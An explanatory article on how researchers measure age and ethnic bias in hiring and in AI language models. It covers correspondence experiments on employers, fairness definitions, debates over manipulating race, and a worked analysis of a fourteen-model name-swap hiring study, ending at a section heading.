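# Measuring age and ethnic bias in AI systems: paired prompts, audits and what their results show

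## How tests for human discrimination came to be used on AI systems

A paired-prompt test checks whether an AI system treats people differently because of their age or ethnicity. The researcher writes two inputs that are identical except for details that indicate age or ethnicity, such as a graduation year or a name, then gives both to the system and compares the responses. Most of the systems tested are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The design predates these models and comes from labour economics, where researchers wanted to show that an employer had passed someone over for being Black, or for being fifty, and not for anything else on the application.

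### The trouble with real applicants

Economists long used records of real workers to measure wage discrimination. They estimated how much of the wage difference between groups was associated with schooling, experience and other recorded traits, and attributed the rest to discrimination. But the rest also includes the effects of everything the records left out, such as motivation or a good professional network, as Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021) point out in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*. Employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so two people who look alike in a survey may look quite different to the person hiring. The missing information can exaggerate discrimination or hide it.

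The same problem arises when a language model does the rating. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as success, but less often if a 4 was enough. With a threshold of 3, the groups had nearly equal success rates. The estimates were imprecise, but even exact ones could not have shown whether the model was biased, because one group might have contained stronger teachers.

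In some experiments on hiring discrimination, researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply in person for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describe several weaknesses of this method. Researchers matched the actors on height, weight, dialect and hairstyle, but no two people are the same in an interview. The actors also knew what the study was about and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the expected result. Because hiring actors was expensive, a study could afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair could substantially change the findings.

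Correspondence experiments avoid most of these problems. Researchers send employers matched written applications from fictitious people, vary the signs of group membership, and count the replies. British researchers were already testing employers in roughly this way around 1970, though some of their early applications differed in education as well as origin.

### What the experiments on employers found

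Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the experiment that made the method standard. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 invented résumés. They sent four résumés to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. The name was the cue to the applicant's identity. Because any résumé could go out under either kind of name, the two groups were similar in quality on average, so a difference in replies too large for chance had to come from the names.

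Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. The gap, meaning one group's average outcome minus the other's, was 3.2 percentage points in favour of White names. An applicant with a White name could expect a callback for about every ten applications, compared with about every fifteen for an applicant with a Black name. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name had the same effect on callbacks as eight additional years of experience.

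Employers differed in ways the overall gap does not show. For 83 per cent of the advertisements, no applicant got a call. About 8.4 per cent of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5 per cent favoured the Black ones, and these differences partly cancel out in the overall gap. Callbacks also do not show who would have been hired. The names only suggested race, and some employers may not have noticed them or read them as the researchers intended.

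Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a scale large enough to examine individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level vacancies at 108 large firms, aiming for 125 vacancies per firm and four pairs of applications per vacancy, each pair with one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted about 25 per cent of the applicants with White names and 23 per cent of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other traits on the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points.

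The gap fell from 3.2 percentage points in 2004 to 2.1 in the later study. As a proportion of the contact rate for Black applicants, it fell much further, from 50 per cent to 9, largely because employers in the later study contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants overall. Headline figures in this field come in both forms and are easy to confuse.

The gap also varied widely between firms, with the worst fifth accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. It varied by type of job too. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analysed 36,880 applications that they had sent to US employers in 2016 and 2017 in the names of new graduates. Black men trailed White men by 5.1 points in management jobs and by 1.7 points in office and administrative support. The researchers think discrimination is more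 likely where employers screen applicants by subjective judgement than where they can rely on a test or certificate. Their evidence is partly experimental, since randomly assigned credentials narrowed the gaps only in jobs with less room for judgement, but they did not assign the jobs themselves at random.

Race has had most of the attention, but age may deserve as much. Lippens and colleagues pooled 306 correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, covering over 900,000 applications, and found discrimination against older candidates at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. In their 2021 working paper, older applicants received about 40 per cent fewer positive responses than younger ones, and racial and ethnic minorities about 34 per cent fewer than majority applicants. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* (2025), a later summary co-written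 by two of the same researchers, gives figures of 34 and 29 per cent. It would be too strong to say that age discrimination is more severe, because the margins of error in the working paper overlap and an age difference of twenty years can't be directly compared with a difference of ethnicity.

A figure from hiring also does not necessarily apply to other decisions. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) compared correspondence experiments on employers and landlords from 2000 to 2024 and found racial and ethnic discrimination about 15 per cent stronger in hiring than in renting. They did not include age.

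### A model in the employer's place

These tests need little adaptation when a language model replaces the employer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of Kline and colleagues, including the lists of names, and gave the applications to fourteen models. Other researchers have extended name-swapping from hiring to everyday advice and medicine. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) sketches this history. The meaning of the results depends on how these programs produce an answer.

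A language model is first trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, is not much use as an assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions, as a page of exam questions would. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as they want. Both stages can affect how a model treats a Black or an older applicant. The original text contains plenty of human prejudice. Post-training suppresses much of the overt kind, but Gaebler and colleagues warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. A gap in a finished model's answers is not enough to determine which stage produced it.

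A prompt is the text someone gives a model. In their experiment's prompt, Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a single word, yes or no. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software running the model picks one. Picking at random according to those probabilities is called sampling.

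If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40, ordinary sampling will produce a "yes" for the same applicant on about six runs in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier word. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of "yes" answers to about 69 per cent, raising it to 2 lowers the share to about 55, and at zero the software always takes the likelier word. Gao and colleagues used zero to get the same decision each time. The drawback is that the researcher sees only which answer is likelier, so a name that lowers "yes" from 90 per cent to 60 has no visible effect, even though one that lowers it from 51 to 49 reverses the decision.

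Researchers can give a model the same résumé under two names, but doing this with an employer risks discovery. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to use different résumés for each advertisement, and Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. A model that receives each version in a fresh session has no record of the other, so researchers can change only the cue and compare the two decisions case by case, whereas the field experiments could only compare averages over many applications.

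Large tests are also easier to run on AI systems than on employers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 résumés into twelve versions each and planned 1,490,400 requests to five models, nearly eighteen times the number of applications in the study of 108 companies.

However, a study that sends a million requests to a handful of models still samples only a handful of decision-makers. The researcher learns very precisely how those models respond to that prompt, but little about other models or prompts. Shared models also matter to applicants, who can apply elsewhere when discrimination is concentrated in certain firms but may face the same gap again if many firms screen with the same model.

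Testing models also raises difficulties that were absent or smaller in tests of employers. Identical requests can return different outputs, as Keita and colleagues note, so a difference between two versions of an application may only reflect variation between runs. Results can also depend on the prompt's wording. Gaebler and colleagues produced four rewordings of their prompt by having another model translate it into a foreign language and back, and the estimated gaps changed only modestly. Other researchers have had less stable results. For example, An and colleagues (2024) found that acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates.

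AI systems are also replaced quickly. A finding about large American employers probably remains valid for some years, but a 2023 result about an AI system may describe a product that hardly anyone still uses. The fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested came out within three years of one another, and the direction of the racial gap changed between the oldest and several of the later ones.

### Whose race, whose ethnicity

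Researchers use the words race, ethnicity and ancestry loosely. Race mostly means one of the broad categories used in American statistics, such as Black, White or Asian. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or origin. Hispanic is the usual American example, while European studies more often compare people by the country or region their families came from. Researchers also use ethnicity as an umbrella term that includes race. Ancestry refers to where a person's forebears lived. The experiments manipulate what a reader will infer, rather than ancestry itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that, strictly speaking, their effects concern how racially distinctive a name sounds.

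No international scheme of categories exists, so Lippens and colleagues had to build their own before they could pool experiments from different countries. Almost two thirds of those experiments took place in Europe, whereas most of the evidence on language models concerns Black and White identities in the United States, often with Hispanic and sometimes Asian names added. Research on language models seldom includes Arab applicants. This omission matters because applicants of Middle Eastern and North African descent face the largest ethnic penalty in the experiments on human employers, with 41 per cent fewer positive responses according to IZA World of Labor.

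A difference between a system's responses to two versions of a prompt supports a claim of bias only if four conditions hold. The difference must come from the change the tester made, not from chance or an accident of wording. That change must convey age or ethnicity and little else. The right answer must not depend on age or ethnicity. And the test must resemble how people use the system.

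## What counts as bias, and when a difference is justified

Researchers who report "bias" in an AI system may have found any of five things. A system can show one without the others, so two people who disagree about whether it is biased may just be using the word differently.

### Five findings with one name

Different treatment of matched people is the closest of the five to the everyday idea of discrimination, and it is what paired prompts measure. For n applications, each tested with a cue for group A and a cue for group B, the gap is the average difference in outcome:

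gap = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)]

Yᵢ(A) is the outcome for application i when it carries a cue for group A, such as a name, with 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection, for example. If the same 500 applications get 300 interviews with group A's names and 280 with group B's, the gap is 4 percentage points in favour of A.

Unequal selection rates concern real applicants, and the tester edits nothing. The usual summary is the selection-rate ratio, also called the adverse impact ratio:

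selection-rate ratio = P(selected | this group) ÷ P(selected | most-selected group)

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has treated a ratio of 80 per cent or lower as a warning sign, a guideline Gaebler and colleagues call the four-fifths rule. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely but does not establish discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish such ratios for automated hiring tools but not to act on a low one.

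Unequal error rates compare the system's decisions with the truth. Write Ŷ for the decision and Y for what would really have happened, such as whether the applicant would have done the job well. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, list a common standard, equality of opportunity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

One test of fairness is whether the system accepts the same share of each group among people who would succeed. Any difference between those shares is a gap in error rates, and a tester can make the same comparison for people who would fail. Both comparisons are difficult because the tester has to find out who would succeed. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the records partly measure policing. A system could therefore have equal error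 rates against those records and still repeat any unfairness in them.

Stereotyped portrayal occurs in the text a model writes rather than in decisions about people. For example, a model asked for stories about retired men might repeatedly make them frail and bad at using phones. There is no selection rate or error rate to compute, because the stories don't decide anything about anyone and no single story is wrong. The pattern appears only across many stories.

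Finally, a system may simply be unstable. Suppose a tester changes the patient's age in 1,000 medical questions, and 70 answers move in favour of the older patient while 70 move the other way. The flip rate is 14 per cent and the gap is zero. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that one model changed its answers to medical exam questions about as often when they reworded a sentence as when they changed the patient's gender. Such instability is a problem for patients, but the flips are evidence of group bias only if they follow a pattern, for example if younger patients gain in decisions about surgery and older patients gain in decisions about pain relief.

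### How a system can pass one test and fail another

A hypothetical screening system selects applicants for interview based only on whether they hold a certain certificate. If 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants hold it, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths guideline. Yet swapping the names on the applications would change no decisions, because the system doesn't use names.

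The error rates depend on who could do the job. If only the certificate holders could do it, the system makes no mistakes. But suppose 60 people in each group could do it, and 15 of the capable Black applicants never had the chance to take the certificate. The system then accepts every capable White applicant but only 75 per cent of the capable Black ones. The selection-rate ratio and the name-swap gap are the same in both cases.

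The opposite result is also possible. Suppose 60 White and 75 Black applicants hold the certificate, and the system interviews every White holder but rejects one in five Black holders. It interviews 60 people from each group, a perfect ratio. If a tester submits all 200 applications under both kinds of name, the versions with White names get 135 interviews and those with Black names get 108, a gap of 13.5 percentage points.

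Something like the first case can happen with real systems. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the teaching applications in their study, the selection-rate ratios hardly changed, and language models could still infer many applicants' race from what was left. A system that never sees a name will pass a name-swap test, but it may still penalise people for their ethnicity through other details.

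Because the measures can disagree, researchers need to specify which harm they are measuring, and many have not. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that the papers' motivations were often vague or inconsistent. They urged researchers to explain which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. Losing a job offer is a different harm from reading a demeaning story about people like oneself, and a measure of one may reveal nothing about the other.

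*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats this as a problem of construct validity, the social-science term for how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe "ethnic discrimination in hiring" directly, so testers use a stand-in, such as a gap in yes-or-no answers after a name swap, and have to argue that it is a good one. They can check whether other measures of the same thing agree with it, though different cues for ethnicity do not always give the same result. They can also check whether it picks up something it shouldn't, such as the social class that a name suggests.

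### From a changed answer to discrimination

A tester can conclude that a system discriminates in use if four conditions hold: the edit caused the difference, it conveyed age or ethnicity and nothing else, the attribute is irrelevant to the right answer, and the test resembles real use. If the test does not resemble real use, the tester can say only that the system discriminated in the test. If the attribute is relevant to the right answer, the system responds to age or ethnicity, perhaps rightly. If the edit also conveyed other things, the system responds to that name or wording, but the tester does not know why. If the edit did not cause the difference, the tester has found nothing about age or ethnicity.

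The first two premises are harder to establish than they seem, because a tester can change a person's age in a prompt only by changing words. Yang and colleagues point out that every such edit changes both the attribute and the wording that conveys it. "Aged 78" and "elderly" both convey age, but "elderly" also suggests frailty. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola call the second premise, as applied to names, the excludability assumption, which is that people respond to the race a name implies and not to some other factor.

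Gaebler and colleagues note that similar name-swap studies have found disparities in opposite directions. They conclude that auditors should test a model separately for each use, with the kinds of people it will assess.

### When age or ancestry belongs in the answer

Statistical analysis of a system's outputs cannot establish that an attribute is irrelevant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can detect whether a model is especially sensitive to a demographic fact, but not whether it should be. Not every case is easy to judge, but two patients with the same broken wrist clearly need the same pain relief whatever their ethnicity.

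Medical diagnosis is the clearest case where age matters. Chest pain is much more likely to mean a heart attack at 75 than at 25, so a model that rated the two risks as equal would be wrong. To check whether a model adjusts too much or too little for age, a tester needs an outside figure, such as how often patients of each age with those symptoms have had a heart attack. Treatment is harder to judge, because age is partly a proxy for frailty. Older patients tolerate surgery less well on average, but if the notes record that a 75-year-old walks five miles a day, age alone is a weaker reason to withhold an operation.

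In retirement advice, age can justify a difference in one part of an answer but not in another. A 30-year-old and a 64-year-old who ask how to invest a pension should usually get different advice, because the younger person has decades to recover from a crash. But their different investment horizons do not justify giving the older person a simpler explanation or suggesting that a relative handle it. A tester can score these parts separately, and can remove much of the legitimate reason for a difference by stating in both prompts when the person will need the money.

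Ancestry can affect genetic risk. The sickle-cell gene is more common among people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa and parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. A model that mentions this risk to a couple planning a child may be giving good advice. But broad American racial categories are a poor guide to the risk, because they group together people whose risks are quite different. A model that mentions sickle cell only when a patient is Black will miss some Greek and Indian carriers. Once both partners have taken a genetic test, their ancestry adds little to the result.

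Hiring is different because the law can forbid employers to use a fact even when it is predictive. An employer might believe that a 60-year-old will leave sooner than a 30-year-old, and for some jobs that may be true on average. US law still bars most employers from rejecting someone aged 40 or over because of age, with narrow exceptions. The reasoning is that employers should judge applicants on what they can do, even when a generalisation about their age group would be statistically useful.

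Calling an attribute irrelevant can therefore mean either that it does not help to predict the right answer or that the decision-maker must not use it even if it does. Evidence can settle the first claim, but the second is a moral or legal judgement, and researchers who rely on it should state that judgement openly.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness that looks much like a paired-prompt test but differs in an important way. A decision is fair to someone, on their account, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a system is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision y and every alternative group a′,

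P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on the person's record, and U is the unobserved background factors. The arrow means that the researcher sets the attribute to a chosen value. To work out the right-hand side, the researcher estimates U from the actual record, switches the attribute, recalculates everything that depends on it, and runs the system on the altered record.

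Counterfactual fairness recalculates every part of the résumé that ethnicity influenced, while a name swap changes only the name. In the certificate example, suppose Black applicants hold the certificate less often because schools in their neighbourhoods don't offer the course. The system passes the name-swap test but fails counterfactual fairness, because some of the people it rejected would have had the certificate if they had been White.

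Ignoring a protected attribute such as ethnicity can create unfairness, as Kusner and colleagues show with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars too but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. If the insurer's model includes ethnicity as well as colour, it can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, and in the simple linear case the resulting price is fair.

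Whoever applies the definition must make the hardest choices. Kusner and colleagues take as given the list of protected attributes and the causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that users must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. The definition also doesn't require accuracy, so a system that decided by coin toss would satisfy it.

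The definition can also lead to controversial conclusions. Suppose one group defaults on loans more often because prejudiced employers keep its members out of work. Even a perfect prediction of default would then be counterfactually unfair. Many lenders would reply that the risk is real and that they didn't cause it. This is a disagreement about who should bear the consequences of other people's discrimination, which a formula can't resolve.

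The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. But age affects almost everything on a résumé, including years of experience, which few people think an employer should ignore. A researcher could use a variant that allows age to affect the decision in some ways but not others. The researcher would then have to decide which ways are fair, which is the same judgement about relevance that a paired prompt requires.

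### Whether ethnicity can vary alone

Paired prompts assume that a tester can change an applicant's ethnicity and leave everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is impossible in principle. On this view, race is a social position that slavery, segregation and immigration law created, not a physical trait like freckles, and it affects how people read everything else about a person. Schools in Black and White neighbourhoods of many American cities differ in average quality because of that history, so an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Giving both applicants a diploma from a mostly White school doesn't solve the problem, because an employer may then make special assumptions about how the Black applicant came to attend it.

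In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that believing in the resurrection of Christ is part of being Catholic, not an effect of it. Someone who tried to measure the effect of Catholicism while holding such beliefs constant would be removing part of what they meant to study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race and sex work similarly. Berkeley's graduate school once admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, and the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Analysts usually treat choice of department as a separate step between sex and admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of some subjects with men is part of what sex means in society, so an analyst can't simply subtract it.

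One reply, from Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to measure instead the effect of the race that a decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can change. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceived race is also a bundle. Experiments have found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about social class and criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a prosecutor who reads that two people, one Black and one White, were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Giving both files the same location introduces a new difference between them, because the location is unsurprising for the Black person and surprising for the White person.

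Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, base their method on the view that race has many components. A researcher can't assign someone a race, but can change one component, such as a name, and measure the effect. They describe two designs: exposing decision-makers to a racial cue, and comparing members of the same group who differ in a component that can change, such as where they live. In their later lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) advise choosing a component that is relevant to the question and closely tied to race. The surname Washington is a good candidate because about 90 per cent of Americans with that name are Black.

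This reply keeps the experiment valid but limits its conclusion to the effect of a name. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that calling the name a part of race does not explain why researchers chose that name. They chose it because it reliably signals race in ordinary life. Weinberger suggests that one could test whether authenticity affects a painting's price by offering a genuine work as a forgery. The painting is still genuine, but the drop in price shows how much buyers care about authenticity. Similarly, a name swap can show that an employer responds to race, provided that the name signals race and not something else.

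Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, go further and argue that race itself can be a cause even if it is socially constructed. If a bird learns to peck at anything red and then pecks at a crimson disc, "it was red" and "it was crimson" are both correct explanations at different levels of detail. They propose that race is likewise a coarse description of finer facts such as appearance, ancestry and schooling. A researcher can model its effects after specifying which finer facts make it up. The name-swap experiment then also assumes that changing the name alone has about the same effect as changing race in this fuller sense, which critics can dispute. *Causal agnosticism about race* more cautiously argues that because race often violates the conditions for causal inference, it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether it is a cause.

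Paired prompts do not depend on the strongest of these claims. Kohler-Hausmann values audit studies and accepts that they can provide evidence of discrimination. On this account, their results are convincing because people widely believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. Most people would agree about two applicants for a warehouse job with the same work history, but agreement is harder to find in other cases. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that a certain kind of Asian-American applicant with a 25 per cent chance of admission would have had more than a 95 per cent chance if treated as African-American. Kohler-Hausmann observes that someone could accept that figure and still deny that it showed wrongful discrimination.

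A paired prompt can show that a model's decision changes when only the name on an application changes. To call the difference ethnic discrimination, the tester must also show that the name signals ethnicity and argue that two applicants with the same credentials deserve the same answer. The tester needs the same argument to call a zero gap fair. Some people will think equal scores are unfair to an applicant who had to overcome much more to earn the same credentials, and a name swap cannot prove them wrong.

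## Paired job applications: design, calculation and results

Gao and colleagues repeated a field experiment on employers, but had language models make the decisions. Their test is simple enough to follow from the choice of vacancies to the final calculation, and it gives a baseline for comparing other hiring studies.

### From job posting to decision

The researchers drew 6,007 US job postings from a commercial database, matching the mix of large firms that Kline and colleagues had tested. They found entry-level jobs by looking for words such as "assistant" and "coordinator" in the titles. After they removed incomplete records, 6,006 remained. The models saw only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, with no description of duties or requirements.

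For each posting, Gao and colleagues built four profiles, with schools and former employers that suited the area and industry. They made two copies of each profile and gave one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They drew the names at random from lists that earlier researchers had compiled for tests of employers. Everything else in the two copies was the same, including age, gender, education and work history.

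Every model received the same yes-or-no question about advancing the candidate to a phone screen. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the researchers switched off the models' ability to work through a problem before answering, so an employer who leaves it on might get different results. They submitted the two copies separately, searched each reply for "yes" or "no", and excluded replies that contained neither. This gave them 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 decisions, for each of the fourteen models.

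### Calculating the gap

A pair can end in four ways. The model may accept both copies, reject both, accept only the one with the White name, or accept only the one with the Black name. Write a for the number of pairs in which it accepts both, b for those in which only the White name succeeds, c for those in which only the Black name succeeds, and n for the total. White names then receive a + b acceptances and Black names a + c, so the gap is

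gap = (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

The pairs in which both copies succeed cancel out. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 and the oldest in the study, b was 953 and c was 443:

gap = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 0.0212

The gap is 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. This is close to the overall gap of 2.1 points among the large employers that Kline and colleagues tested, and larger than the 1.6-point gap within individual employers that Gao and colleagues cite from the same experiment. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent. The model's gap looks tiny as a ratio of acceptance rates, which is about 0.98. It looks much larger when measured by rejections, because the model turned down about 10 per cent of applicants with Black names and 8 per cent of those with White names.

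### McNemar's test

Chance alone could produce some difference between 953 and 443. McNemar's test, which statisticians have used for paired yes-or-no data since the 1940s, measures how surprising the difference would be if names had no systematic effect. In that case each discordant pair, meaning one with different decisions for its two copies, would be equally likely to favour either name. The 1,396 discordant pairs would behave like 1,396 tosses of a fair coin. Heads would come up about 698 times, give or take 19, and a count of 953 is more than thirteen times that margin away. The test puts this into one number:

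χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. The 1 in the formula corrects for counts being whole numbers, and it barely changes the result with counts this large.

The other 22,628 pairs don't appear in the formula, because a pair with the same decision for both names gives no information about which name the model prefers. They do affect the gap, since n includes them. If the researchers had added 100,000 applicants whom the model rejected under either name, McNemar's statistic would still be 186, but the gap would fall from 2.12 points to 0.41. A tester can use the statistic to judge how confident to be that a preference exists, but needs the gap to see how often it changes the outcome for the applicants in the test.

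Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Strong profiles tend to succeed under both names and weak ones to fail, so comparing the copies removes most of the variation between applicants. Gao and colleagues would have needed nearly three times as many unpaired applications to estimate GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as precisely.

### Why pairs from one posting belong together

The coin-toss reasoning assumes that the pairs are independent, but each posting supplied four of them. If something about a firm or job title makes a model more responsive to names, all four pairs may tend toward the same result, and counting them separately would make the finding look more certain than it is. In the extreme case where the four pairs always agreed, the study would effectively have 6,006 observations, and its margin of error would be twice as wide.

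Gao and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their set, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs from each, and recalculated the gap. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating every pair as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places. The grouping evidently made little difference here, probably because each pair had its own profile and names.

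The interval from resampling postings shows how much the gap might change with other vacancies, but not with another list of names, because the same names recur throughout the experiment.

### Fourteen models

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Of the thirteen models from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap, though their estimates slightly favoured Black names.

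These eight models cover the range of results:

| Model and year | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Flip rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 for White names |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | 0.61 for Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 for Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16 for Black names, not significant |
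| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% | 1.04 for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 for Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.14 for Black names, not significant |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | 1.60 for Black names |

The flip rates are a poor guide to the gaps. Changing the name altered GPT-oss-120b's decision in more than one pair in nine, but almost equally in both directions. Gemma-4-31B's decision changed one-fifth as often, but the changes clearly favoured Black names.

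All of these gaps are modest. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest, accepting White names at about 93 per cent of the rate for Black names, well above the four-fifths guideline. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 per cent of applicants in the comparison of races but 45 per cent in a companion comparison of men and women that used the same postings and instruction. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Because a model's overall acceptance rate can shift that much, the exact size of its gap is less reliable than the direction shared by most of the models tested.

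### What the earlier studies found

The best-known studies from 2024 tested models that developers have since replaced, so their results are now historical. They still help explain why hiring studies have conflicting findings, because their designs differ in ways that can change the direction of a gap between groups.

Gaebler and colleagues used the most detailed applications. They made eight versions of each application from the 801 real applicants for teaching jobs described earlier, one for every combination of two genders and four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities chosen at random. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Each model read the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's interview,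 wrote a summary, and gave scores from 1 to 5.

They tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several early versions of Claude. Most rated Asian, Black and Hispanic versions moderately higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral. The researchers clustered their results by original applicant, for the same reason that Gao and colleagues clustered theirs by posting. They also asked the models to identify each applicant's race. In most cases the answers matched the intended race more than 90 per cent of the time, so the models had generally detected the cue.

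*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found the opposite in a study of résumé search. It reported a preference for White names in 85.1 per cent of cases, where each case is a statistical test rather than an applicant. The researchers used three embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They put different names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10 per cent of résumés most similar to each description. For each model and occupation, they then tested whether White and Black names appeared equally often among those selected.

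Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests, so the 85 per cent figure means that White names had a statistically significant advantage in about 23 of them. It does not mean that White applicants won 85 per cent of the time, and it does not measure the size of the advantage. The study reports that Black names had the advantage in 8.6 per cent of tests, which cannot be exactly right, because no whole number of tests out of 27 gives that percentage.

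The choice of names mattered even more. In the main experiment, the White first names were about five and a half times as common in a large collection of text as the Black ones, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about as common as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. The original result may therefore owe more to how common the names were in text than to the race they suggested. An employer would still see the disparity if real applicants' names differed in frequency as they did in the main experiment, but the cause would be different.

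An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of a job application. The prompts did not state the outcome, so the model had to choose it. They combined 41 job roles (including one left unspecified), five phrasings and four versions of the applicant's qualifications into 820 templates, then inserted 300 first names. The models produced more than two million emails, which a separate program sorted into acceptances and rejections with the names hidden.

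Across six groups defined by race and gender, the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in several models. White men and Black women were above average in only some models. The applicants had no résumés, so these results are better evidence of what the models associate with a name than of how they would screen applications.

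### White men without degrees

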